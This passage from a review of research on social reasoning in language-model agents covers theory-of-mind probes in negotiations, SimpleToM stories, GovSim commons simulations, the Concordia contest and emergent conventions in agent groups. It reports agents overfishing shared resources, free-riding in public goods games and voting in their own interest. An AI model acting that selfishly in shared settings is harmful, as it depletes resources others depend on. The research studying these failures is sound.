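Changing r should not change the model's answers, but they shifted towards its own table. This made them more accurate only where the table happened to contain the right answer. Tests in which the characters want similar things will therefore make a model look better at understanding others than it is.

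A small shift is arguably sensible, because a person's own tastes are some evidence, though weak, of what people in general want. Somebody who cares most about pay might reasonably guess that others do too, and the model did not know that software had assigned the tables. Alternatively, the model may simply have copied from whatever table was in the prompt. Li and colleagues did not test an irrelevant table, such as a third person's, which would have distinguished copying from projection.

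The effect did depend on what changed in the prompt. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in an assertive or accommodating tone, with the offers unchanged, made a difference of 5.3 points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change accuracy on the top priority, although the model predicted that senior negotiators would hold out for slightly more.

The probes also tested second-order beliefs by having the model take the role of one negotiator and say what the other negotiator believed the first one's top priority was. Its answer matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation much better than they infer what the speakers have in mind. But the same model answered for both sides, so it was predicting its own reading of the transcript, and two different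 models might agree less.

These results come from agents with no dedicated component for modelling a partner and no reflection or memory beyond the negotiation. They show what a language model does by default, the baseline a social layer would have to beat. They provide little evidence about whether better understanding leads to better deals. Where the probes had been more accurate, the agreements settled the compatible issue in the best way more often (26.7% versus 18.8%), but they lost almost as much value overall as the others. Testing for a causal effect would require telling the negotiators what the other side wants.

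### Knowing what a partner wants and acting on it

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. Depending on the condition, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The team mainly used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

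When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller got a worse deal than when neither side knew, and the buyer got a better one, although the extra information should have helped the seller. Informed agents often named the other side's priorities correctly and early in their written reasoning, but then tended to grant what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return.

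Cosentino and colleagues measured this with two quantities for each new offer:

c = Σ max(0, d · Δ)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) · Δ

Here Δ is the change in one term of the offer. The sum in c covers the terms that the agent mentions when it reasons about the other side, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. A positive c means that the agent has conceded something it believes the other side wants. The sum in g covers the K terms that matter most to the agent, with weights θ, so a positive g means that the agent has gained on its own priorities. For example, a seller who lowers the price for an eager buyer should get a larger down payment in exchange, which would make both c and g positive. The agents made concessions but did not reliably pair them with such gains.

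In a further experiment, the agents had to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Single offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The first price named predicted the outcome better than the agents' actual preferences did.

A dedicated module may do better. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines the other parties' numerical proposals with what they say, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate what they want. This led to higher agreement rates than letting a language model infer the preferences directly. The result is promising for explicit partner models, but the method assumes that everyone speaks sincerely, and agreement is a weak measure of success. Li and colleagues' agents agreed almost every time but still failed to capture a fifth of the available value.

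The same gap appears in much simpler situations. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written and checked with the help of language models and human annotators. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions. In this case, they ask whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

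| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

All four models answer the question about Mary's knowledge almost perfectly, but all do worse when they have to use that answer. Reasoning step by step doesn't always help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

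This resembles the projection in the negotiations, except that the model attributes its own information to someone else instead of its own preferences. The problem seems to depend on how directly the question refers to beliefs. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) repeated a psychological experiment on people's tendency to let their own knowledge bias their judgement of what others believe. GPT-5 showed no such tendency. But on the second and third questions in *SimpleToM*, which don't mention belief, it often answered as though Mary knew about the mould.

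The table probably exaggerates the contrast, because the right answers hardly vary. The main character is always unaware, so a model that answered "no" to every first question would score 100%. The behaviour in the third question is always reasonable, so a model that tended to call any behaviour unreasonable when food is mouldy or a snake is loose would score badly, even if it understood that Mary was unaware. Adding stories in which the character knows about the danger would help to separate these tendencies from a failure to apply knowledge.

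Gu and colleagues closed much of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by putting its own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on the behaviour question and from 24.9% to 84.1% on the reasonableness question. With the same reminder, GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on reasonableness. An architecture could supply such reminders automatically by passing the agent's beliefs about others to the call that chooses its action, as Concordia's components can.

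*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tests Concordia itself in this way, using 200 short scenes in which one character makes a remark and the other has to respond. In one scene, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", and the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the remark is a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is more likely asking whether the window will still open. Each agent's memory contained its own beliefs and, in some versions, the other character's. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, often chose an action that did not fit those beliefs.

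This test is the closest of these to a generative agent, but the researchers wrote the memories in advance, and the agent picked its action from four options. An agent that had built its own memories over many encounters might do better or worse. The model is also small and dated, so the result mainly shows that an agent can store a belief about someone without using it.

Games with a fixed opponent measure the gap most cleanly, because the best response is obvious. In *Position*, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The measure is regret, the number of points per round by which a player falls short of perfect play. A win is worth 1 point and a defeat −1, so random play has a regret of 1.

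Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions. A newer model, Llama 3 70B, had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt contained the opponent's next move. A short conventional program that learned only from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

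A model can also play well without being able to state reliably what its opponent will do. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, had a regret of 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, although it named the opponent's next move correctly only 64% of the time. Against opponents that reacted to its own play, however, its regret was 0.91, little better than choosing at random.

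## Shared resources and conflicting interests

When several agents share a resource, the choice that earns one agent the most this month can leave everyone with less later. A player facing an opponent who always plays rock has no such trade-off and only has to find the winning move. A social layer could help by predicting how much the other agents will take or what agreement they would accept. It could also do harm, because an agent that expects the others to overfish a lake has a reason to take the fish first.

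### Five fishermen and one lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a stock of some resource. In the fishery version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches. The software carries out all five choices at once, reports what everyone caught and opens a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover. A run lasts at most twelve months.

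The largest total catch that doesn't shrink a stock h is

f = max{x : 2(h − x) ≥ h} = h/2

With a full lake, f is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If everyone takes 10 a month, the lake falls to 50 and recovers to 100 each time, and each agent can take 120 tons in a year. If everyone takes 12, the first month leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so each ends up with a total of about 32 tons.

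An agent can still gain by taking more than its share if the others help restore the stock afterwards. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, and to refill it the group must limit itself to 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons and the others get 16 each, compared with 20 each if everyone had taken 10 tons a month.

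GovSim's agents have memory and reflection like those of Smallville's characters, but simpler planning. They have no separate component for modelling each other, and they store other agents' catches and messages in memory like any other event. GovSim therefore mainly tests what the individual layer can do when agents see each other's behaviour and can talk.

Piatti and colleagues added two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factory owners polluting a river. They ran each model five times per scenario. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve months.

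| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

All the other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, failed in every run, and most exhausted the resource in the first month. The results date from early 2024 and newer models do better, but the differences between the columns are still informative. GPT-4 Turbo sustained the lake in every run but the pasture in none, although the right number is 10 in both. A model that was simply cooperative or greedy would behave the same way in both, so much of GPT-4 Turbo's failure on the pasture must come from misjudging what happens to the grass.

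### Talk, beliefs and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of conversation by removing the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. Averaged over models and scenarios, the share of catches above the sustainable limit nearly doubled, from about 24% to 45%. They report this increase as 21% in one place and 22% in another, but these figures are percentage points.

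Survival time changed less. Without the chat, runs were about one month shorter on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). GPT-4o still lasted twelve months in every lake run, but its survival time in the river scenario fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. Qwen-110B lasted longer on the lake without the chat.

Piatti and colleagues also report that the ability to form beliefs about other agents correlates strongly (0.83) with survival time. The test of this ability is mostly arithmetic, so the correlation is weaker evidence for theory of mind than it appears. The test asks for the maximum each fisherman can catch so that the stock recovers to at least N tons. It omits a companion test's assumption that everyone catches the same amount. A model can pass by dividing half the stock by five, without considering what anyone else thinks or intends.

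Another test asks a model to choose its own catch with no group around it. Accuracy on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models, compared with 82% for the belief test. The test predicts survival this well partly because its question is nearly the same as the one that opens every run, and many runs ended after a single month.

A high score on the belief test doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within the limit. Llama 3 70B answered 76% of the belief questions correctly for the lake and 97% for the river. When it chose its own catch, it stayed within the limit at most 4% of the time, and it destroyed the resource in the first month of every run. Like the models in *SimpleToM*, it didn't apply information that it could give when asked directly.

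In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, with instructions to make money and not to care whether the lake had any fish in future. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the catches became much less equal. The established group still saved the lake in all five runs, but it lost the pasture and the river every time. In one published fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. This exchange is the best example in GovSim of agents defending a norm, although it comes from the scenario that GPT-4o already handled without trouble.

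### What if everybody does that?

Piatti and colleagues based their remedy on *universalization*, a principle from moral philosophy that means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They trace the idea to Kant. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month", with f(t) replaced by the current limit per agent, such as 10 tons. On average, agents survived four months longer and collected 29 more units each.

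The sentence contains both a moral prompt and the answer to the arithmetic. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery runs with the same wording. Neither team tested either part on its own.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the exact limit mattered. Its agents already saved the lake every time, so universalization could not improve their survival rate. But their average catch rose from 71 tons each to 117, close to the maximum of 120. Considering the others should have made the agents more careful, if anything, whereas an exact limit showed them that they could take more.

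The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation for other models. Llama 3 70B could already calculate the limit when asked, yet with the added sentence it went from losing the lake in one month to saving it in all five runs. The sentence seems to have helped more as a reminder at the moment of choice than as a calculation. It didn't help on the pasture, where the model still failed in the first month. I think the sentence both supplies the arithmetic and acts as a reminder, and it may or may not also work as a social principle.

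Curvo and colleagues ran each of the original models three times and confirmed which pass and which fail. Among newer models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake from being emptied in every run without help. GPT-4o mini emptied it in the first month, but when its memory contained the universalization sentence, it survived all twelve months and caught the maximum.

Curvo and colleagues also tested the models on a story with the same mathematics, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. Most of the models that had ruined the lake within two months, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, kept the house liveable for the full year. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake, perhaps because people often write about chore rotas. Whatever the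 reason, a model's results in one story are poor evidence that it is generally disposed to cooperate.

In mixed groups, survival depended heavily on the number of overfishers. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini survived in all three runs. With two GPT-4o minis, one run in three survived, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk. When the stock lasted long enough for a conversation, GPT-4o mini usually cut its catch to a sustainable level. But four GPT-4 Turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months with one GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4 Turbo had survived every run when grouped only with copies of itself.

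### Later versions of the lake

GovSim's original agents had no social layer, so its effect could not be tested by removing it. Yuan and colleagues made the comparison in 2026, running all three scenarios on a Qwen3.5 model without any communication. The methods differed only in their reasoning instructions. The table shows the average share of the twelve months that the resource survived, over 50 games per scenario.

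| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent (infers others' intentions and complements them) | 29% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| ReAct | 47% | 21% | 12% | 27% |
| Predicting the others' next actions | 63% | 20% | 14% | 32% |
| Hypothetical Minds | 81% | 36% | 23% | 47% |
| Rejecting arbitrary conventions | 84% | 50% | 44% | 59% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 72% | 85% | 85% |

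Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting others backfires here because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. That may explain why ProAgent did worse than ReAct, but it doesn't fit the other two predicting methods, which lasted longer than ReAct on average. Hypothetical Minds, which tests its guesses about other agents, lasted almost twice as long.

Still, the two best methods don't involve predicting what other agents will do. Theory of Scene has each agent judge whether one agent's use of a resource takes it away from the others and, if so, divide it into shares. Yuan and colleagues used the same wording for the lake, for Overcooked and for picking up items, so the wording can't have included the sustainable catch. This makes the result better evidence than the universalization runs that a principle about sharing can help by itself, at least with a model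 that can do the arithmetic. Adding the same questions to the agents that predict others raised their survival only from 32% to 39%.

Another kind of social information is an attitude towards each partner. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote such attitudes into the agents' instructions. Every agent read how each pair regarded each other, or how much they trusted or influenced each other. In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave clearly better results than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models and the three kinds of relation.

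Testing whether a social record helps requires a comparison with agents given no such text, rather than between friends and enemies. Against that baseline, the results were mixed. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama 3.3 70B improved in several set-ups, and GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-3-32B improved in some and got worse in others. Even telling agents that all relations were neutral produced different results from telling them nothing. An ablation that deletes a partner profile therefore also removes wording that affects behaviour, whatever the profile says. Shen and colleagues also assigned the relations in advance, so the agents had learned nothing true about each other.

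Memory and reasoning don't reliably produce restraint either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer record of past defections reduces cooperation in repeated games, and that explicit reasoning makes this worse because agents use the record to justify retaliation. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where each player can benefit from what the others contribute.

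*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all of GovSim's agents have the same role and the same right to harvest. An equal split is therefore easy to agree on. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) sharpens the conflict by making each agent need seven tons per month. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. Rehm ran eight newer models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each.

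In 52.5% of runs on the ordinary lake, which can feed everyone, no agent starved during the year. The figure rose to 75.0% when the agents could also propose laws as short programs and vote on them, but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). These models had not solved the problem, though none of them is among the strongest of late 2026.

Rehm then shrank the lake until it could sustain only 28 tons of fishing per month. Five agents need 35, so without savings from elsewhere, they cannot all stay. Laws helped in only one of 40 runs. Across all the lakes, agents often proposed exiling a member, but when the preview of a law named the victim, it passed only 1.6% of the time. In a controlled test, voters approved the same removal in 8% of ballots when the preview named who would be removed, and in 55% when the removal would happen later.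 Agents also voted in their own interest. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they removed its own.

A common fund of 100 tons raised the share of runs with survival and no starvation to 27.5%, and almost all of those runs kept all five agents. Extended reasoning reached the same percentage, but only by reducing the number of agents. The fund helped more to keep the group together than better reasoning about the others did.

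### A contest with unfamiliar partners

The designers of all these groups knew in advance what problem their agents would face. The 2024 Concordia contest instead tested agents in situations and with partners that their designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which attracted 197 participants. Of the teams that took part, 25 submitted a final agent.

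Every agent in the contest ran on Gemma 2, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, and the rules limited the number of model calls per step. Teams wrote only the scaffold around the model, such as the components that summarize a situation or describe another agent. Most comparisons neither fix the language model nor limit computation.

The agents faced five kinds of situation:

- In **Pub Coordination**, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, which may turn out to be closed.
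- In **Haggling**, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In **Labor Collective Action**, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking.
- In **Reality Show**, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- In **State Formation**, the elders of two villages negotiate a defence pact and have to satisfy their own people.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In *resident* mode, the team's agent controls most of the characters, and a background agent from the organizers or another team controls the rest. In a strike, for example, a team's agent might control four of five workers. This mode tests whether a cooperative group keeps cooperating when an outsider does not. In *visitor* mode, the team's agent controls a minority of the characters and has to fit in with a majority it has never met. A visitor that joins a group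 with a sensible custom should notice and follow it, even if its own habits would have worked equally well in its own group.

Agents could usually do well only by finding deals that benefited everyone. The organizers also included some partners who offered no such opportunity, to catch agents that cooperate blindly. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. The organizers' baseline, the rational agent, ranked 16th of 26, but only five entries beat it by a statistically significant margin.

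### Whether social components won

The five best entries and the baseline then played each other in a final. Both stages used Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss.

| Agent | First stage (rank) | Final | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1433 | Chooses one of several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 | Infers a model of the situation and the other agents, then asks for advice based on game theory |
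| Super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 | Considers each agent's mental state and avoids risk |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 | Looks for common ground between the others and keeps its own profit in view |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 | Rates the possible loss from each action and picks the smallest |
| Synthetic_tom | 1523 (10) | – | Infers others' goals, beliefs and likely actions |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16) | 1459 | Baseline |
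| J7_se7en | 1412 (26) | – | Answers questions about emotions, social standing and group dynamics |

Cgcal won the final. Under the usual Elo formula, its 102-point lead over the baseline gives it an expected score of about 64% against it, where 50% would mean the two were equal. MegaMind, which led the first stage, finished below the baseline, although three other ways of scoring the final placed it fourth. The first-stage ranking also depended on the scoring method, and one alternative dropped Cgcal from 4th to 13th.

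Several of the best agents, including the winner, represent the others in some way, but social components appear throughout the rankings. Synthetic_tom, the entry most plainly built on theory of mind, came tenth. J7_se7en, which also considered its social position at length, came last. An agent designed to recognize and cooperate with copies of itself, which should have been useful in resident mode, finished 20th. By contrast, the loss aversion agent, whose design concerns only its own losses, came third in the final.

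The contest had no ablations, so we can't tell from its results what any of these components contributed. Among teams that answered a survey, those that rated their programming skill higher tended to place better (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where a lower number is better). An agent with a partner model may therefore have won because it was well built. Removing the search for common ground from Cgcal and comparing the two versions would be a small experiment, and it would give more evidence about the social layer than the contest rankings do.

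### Persuading others and enforcing norms

The organizers labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities it seemed to need. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues then estimated each agent's abilities. The top agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, and the weakest agents stood out for failing to discourage antisocial behaviour.

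These abilities are estimated from scores on 14 scenarios, many of which had several labels. A strike, for example, needs persuasion, calculation and some way to deal with strike-breakers, so the statistics can only partly separate the abilities. Still, the pattern is consistent with the conversations in GovSim, where negotiation made up more than half of what agents said, while excuses and punishment together made up about 1%.

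Both are also tasks where predicting a partner isn't enough. An agent can correctly expect a colleague to break the strike but have no argument that would change the colleague's mind. It may also have no way to punish the colleague, or may lose by doing so. It's unclear from the contest how much of the weakness comes from the scaffolds rather than the model, because Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of its task, and teams often saw their agents say one thing and do another. Several teams also reported much better scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to partners they already knew.

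## Whether interacting agents become more than a collection of individuals

The Concordia contest scored each agent separately, but some properties belong only to a group, such as whether two agents get in each other's way. Researchers have looked for group properties in small experiments and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Finding such a property doesn't show that the agents have a social layer, because agents can produce patterns together without representing anything about each other.

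### Information that only a pair carries

Suppose Agents A and B each toss a fair coin to choose between the plates and the pans. Let Y be 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. Y is the exclusive-or of the two choices.

| Agent A | Agent B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plates | Plates | 0 |
| Plates | Pans | 1 |
| Pans | Plates | 1 |
| Pans | Pans | 0 |

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y are removed by knowing X. Here Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing that Agent A chose the plates leaves the chance of different jobs at one half, so A's coin gives 0 bits. B's coin alone also gives 0 bits, but the two coins together determine Y and so give 1 bit. Synergy is information that several sources provide jointly but not individually.

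Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a scheme that splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, as when both agents have seen that the dishwasher is full. Unique information comes from only one, as when only Agent B has looked in the pantry. Standard information theory supplies three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part themselves. They often set redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For the coins this is 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. Other definitions exist, some with incompatible requirements, so the amount of synergy in real data can depend on the definition.

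Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if that behaviour carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This criterion would make loose claims about teams testable, but the coin example shows that it is easy to meet. Synergy there is as high as possible, even though neither agent needs to know that the other exists and the two pick the same job half the time.

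### Ten agents and one hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden target. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and did not know the group's size.

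Identical agents do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 87. If all ten halve the remaining range in the same way, they eventually all guess 8, for a total of 80, and then all guess 9, for a total of 90. They can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, they have to act differently from each other, for example with three staying at 8 while seven go to 9.

Riedl compared three prompts:

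- The **plain** prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- The **persona** prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The **theory-of-mind** prompt kept the persona and told the agent to think about what others might guess, to consider their roles, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

Every group given the theory-of-mind instruction also had personas, so the experiment can't show what the instruction does by itself. The instruction also describes the behaviour Riedl was looking for, so agents that took on complementary roles may only have been following it.

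The main test for synergy compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, meaning its total minus the target. Xₖ,ₜ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and the sum adds up how well each agent's guess predicts it separately. A positive S means the group's current error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions combined. A negative S doesn't rule out synergy, because when agents move together, the sum counts the same information several times.

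A second test takes two agents at a time and measures how much information about their next guesses is available only by combining their current guesses. It can miss patterns that involve more than two agents, but Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Agents that ignore each other could pass the first test because they all react to the same feedback. That feedback depends on the total, so the current total helps to predict the next one. Riedl therefore compared the real groups with shuffled data and with simulated agents. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which preserved the total but destroyed any lasting roles. Another reordered short blocks of rounds, which kept each agent's identity but broke up the longer sequence. The simulated agents only halved the range and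 had no synergy by design.

With GPT-4.1 as the language model and 200 groups per prompt, the average corrected score S was above zero under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy depends on pooling the groups. The test on pairs gave clearer results, with 32% of groups passing.

Prompting agents to think about others did not make this synergy stronger. With the plain prompt, 37% of groups passed the pair test, compared with 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. On one stricter version, which sorted guesses into three levels and used the simulated agents as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). When Riedl kept the three levels but removed a simple time trend instead, the theory-of-mind groups failed (p = 0.991) and the other two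 passed. Riedl trusts the comparison with simulated agents more, but the result is weak evidence because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

The theory-of-mind prompt made the groups more orderly. The guesses of three agents at a time helped to predict the group's next error only with this prompt. But three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two among them, so Riedl attributes the greater order to alignment between pairs rather than to synergy among larger sets.

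### Different roles and better results

Riedl tested whether agents took on lasting roles by checking whether some consistently guessed higher than others, or whether they changed their guesses at different rates. With GPT-4.1, more groups showed such differences with personas than without, and the theory-of-mind prompt increased the number further. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

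Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, with about 100 groups for each model and prompt:

| Model | Success: plain / persona / theory of mind | Groups with distinct roles: plain / persona / theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 86% / 92% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 68% / 77% / 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 64% / 77% / 86% |
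| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | 89% / 94% / 97% |

Personas raised the success rate of every model in the table, and the gains for Gemini and Qwen3 are unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction raised success by 2 points for one model and lowered it for the other three. Qwen3's 13-point drop is of borderline statistical significance.

A persona contains no information about the other agents. It probably helps because it makes agents differ, like the Leader and Follower labels that helped Yuan and colleagues' agents divide items. It did not matter which personas a group had or how varied they were. In an earlier set of 7,150 runs without personas, raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half, which also suggests that the agents mainly needed some way to avoid acting identically.

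Different roles are not enough for a group to succeed either. The small Llama model's agents took different roles in most groups but rarely found the number. Riedl reports that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success for GPT-4.1, but the two together did (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs both a shared aim and different contributions. The theory-of-mind prompt's estimated effect on success through increased synergy was 3.4 percentage points, just short of significance (p = 0.053).

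An agent that reasons about others without information about them can get stuck, as Qwen3's agents did. They noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and some realized that the others' guesses might have changed. Since they couldn't find out, they reconsidered the same options endlessly. Riedl worked around this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were re-evaluating it more than once.

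Riedl also states that the experiment doesn't test whether a team beats a single agent. In this game, the team would probably lose, because one agent guessing the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine tries by halving the range. The task is hard only because ten agents have to produce the total without seeing each other's contributions. Whether a team shows synergy is therefore a separate question from whether it outperforms a single agent with the same budget.

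### Shared names without partner models

A group can also settle on a convention without any agent planning it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each step, the software picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

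The prompt contains the rules and the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices, the results and the agent's score. It doesn't identify the partners or mention that there is a larger group. An agent therefore can't track any particular partner and has no reason to aim for agreement across the population.

For each of the four models tested, the agents nevertheless all came to use the same letter. Three of the models reached this agreement by the fifteenth round, counted for the population as a whole. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

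Flint Ashery and colleagues also examined single decisions in a version with only two letters, Q and M. After one successful encounter, a Llama 3.1 70B agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After one failure, it switched to the other letter 97.3% of the time. Two agents that fail to match therefore usually swap letters, which leaves the total number of Qs and Ms unchanged. With longer memories, agents favored M. After a success followed by a failure, agents that had been using Q switched to M 93.6% of the time, while agents that had been using M switched to Q only 84.1% of the time. This difference gives M a small gain, so more agents encounter it and it spreads.

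With empty memories, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. By their third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias therefore arises from the interaction, and testing a single agent without a history would miss it. Reaching a convention doesn't require a language model, since a simple mathematical model of the naming game produces a similar path to agreement.

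This is good evidence that a group-wide pattern needs no explicit partner model, but the agents may still do some social reasoning. The prompt includes instructions to think step by step and to maximize a player's points given how the co-player behaves, so the model may well predict the next partner's letter within a single call. If so, it bases the prediction on five past encounters with unnamed partners, which an ordinary memory can supply.

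In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, Barrie and Tornberg (2025) object that the models recognize the game and reproduce conventions from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single opponent. The best strategy in such a game is to stick with the first letter that works. If all agents did that, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the population would never agree.

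The dispute matters more for whether the conventions are spontaneous than for whether they require a social layer. An agent that copies successful letters because its training data included coordination games still has no model of its partner. It is less clear how far the result extends. Letters are easy to copy, and *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) cites earlier research in which pairs of AI systems failed to develop conventions for referring to things and became less accurate over the rounds.

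### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a much larger and less tidy test. It is a forum like Reddit, with topic-based communities called submolts, where the accounts belong to AI agents that people have set up. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that Li (2026) describes in *The Moltbook Illusion*. A file named SOUL.md describes each agent's personality, and the software wakes the agent every few hours to browse the site and decide whether to post or comment.

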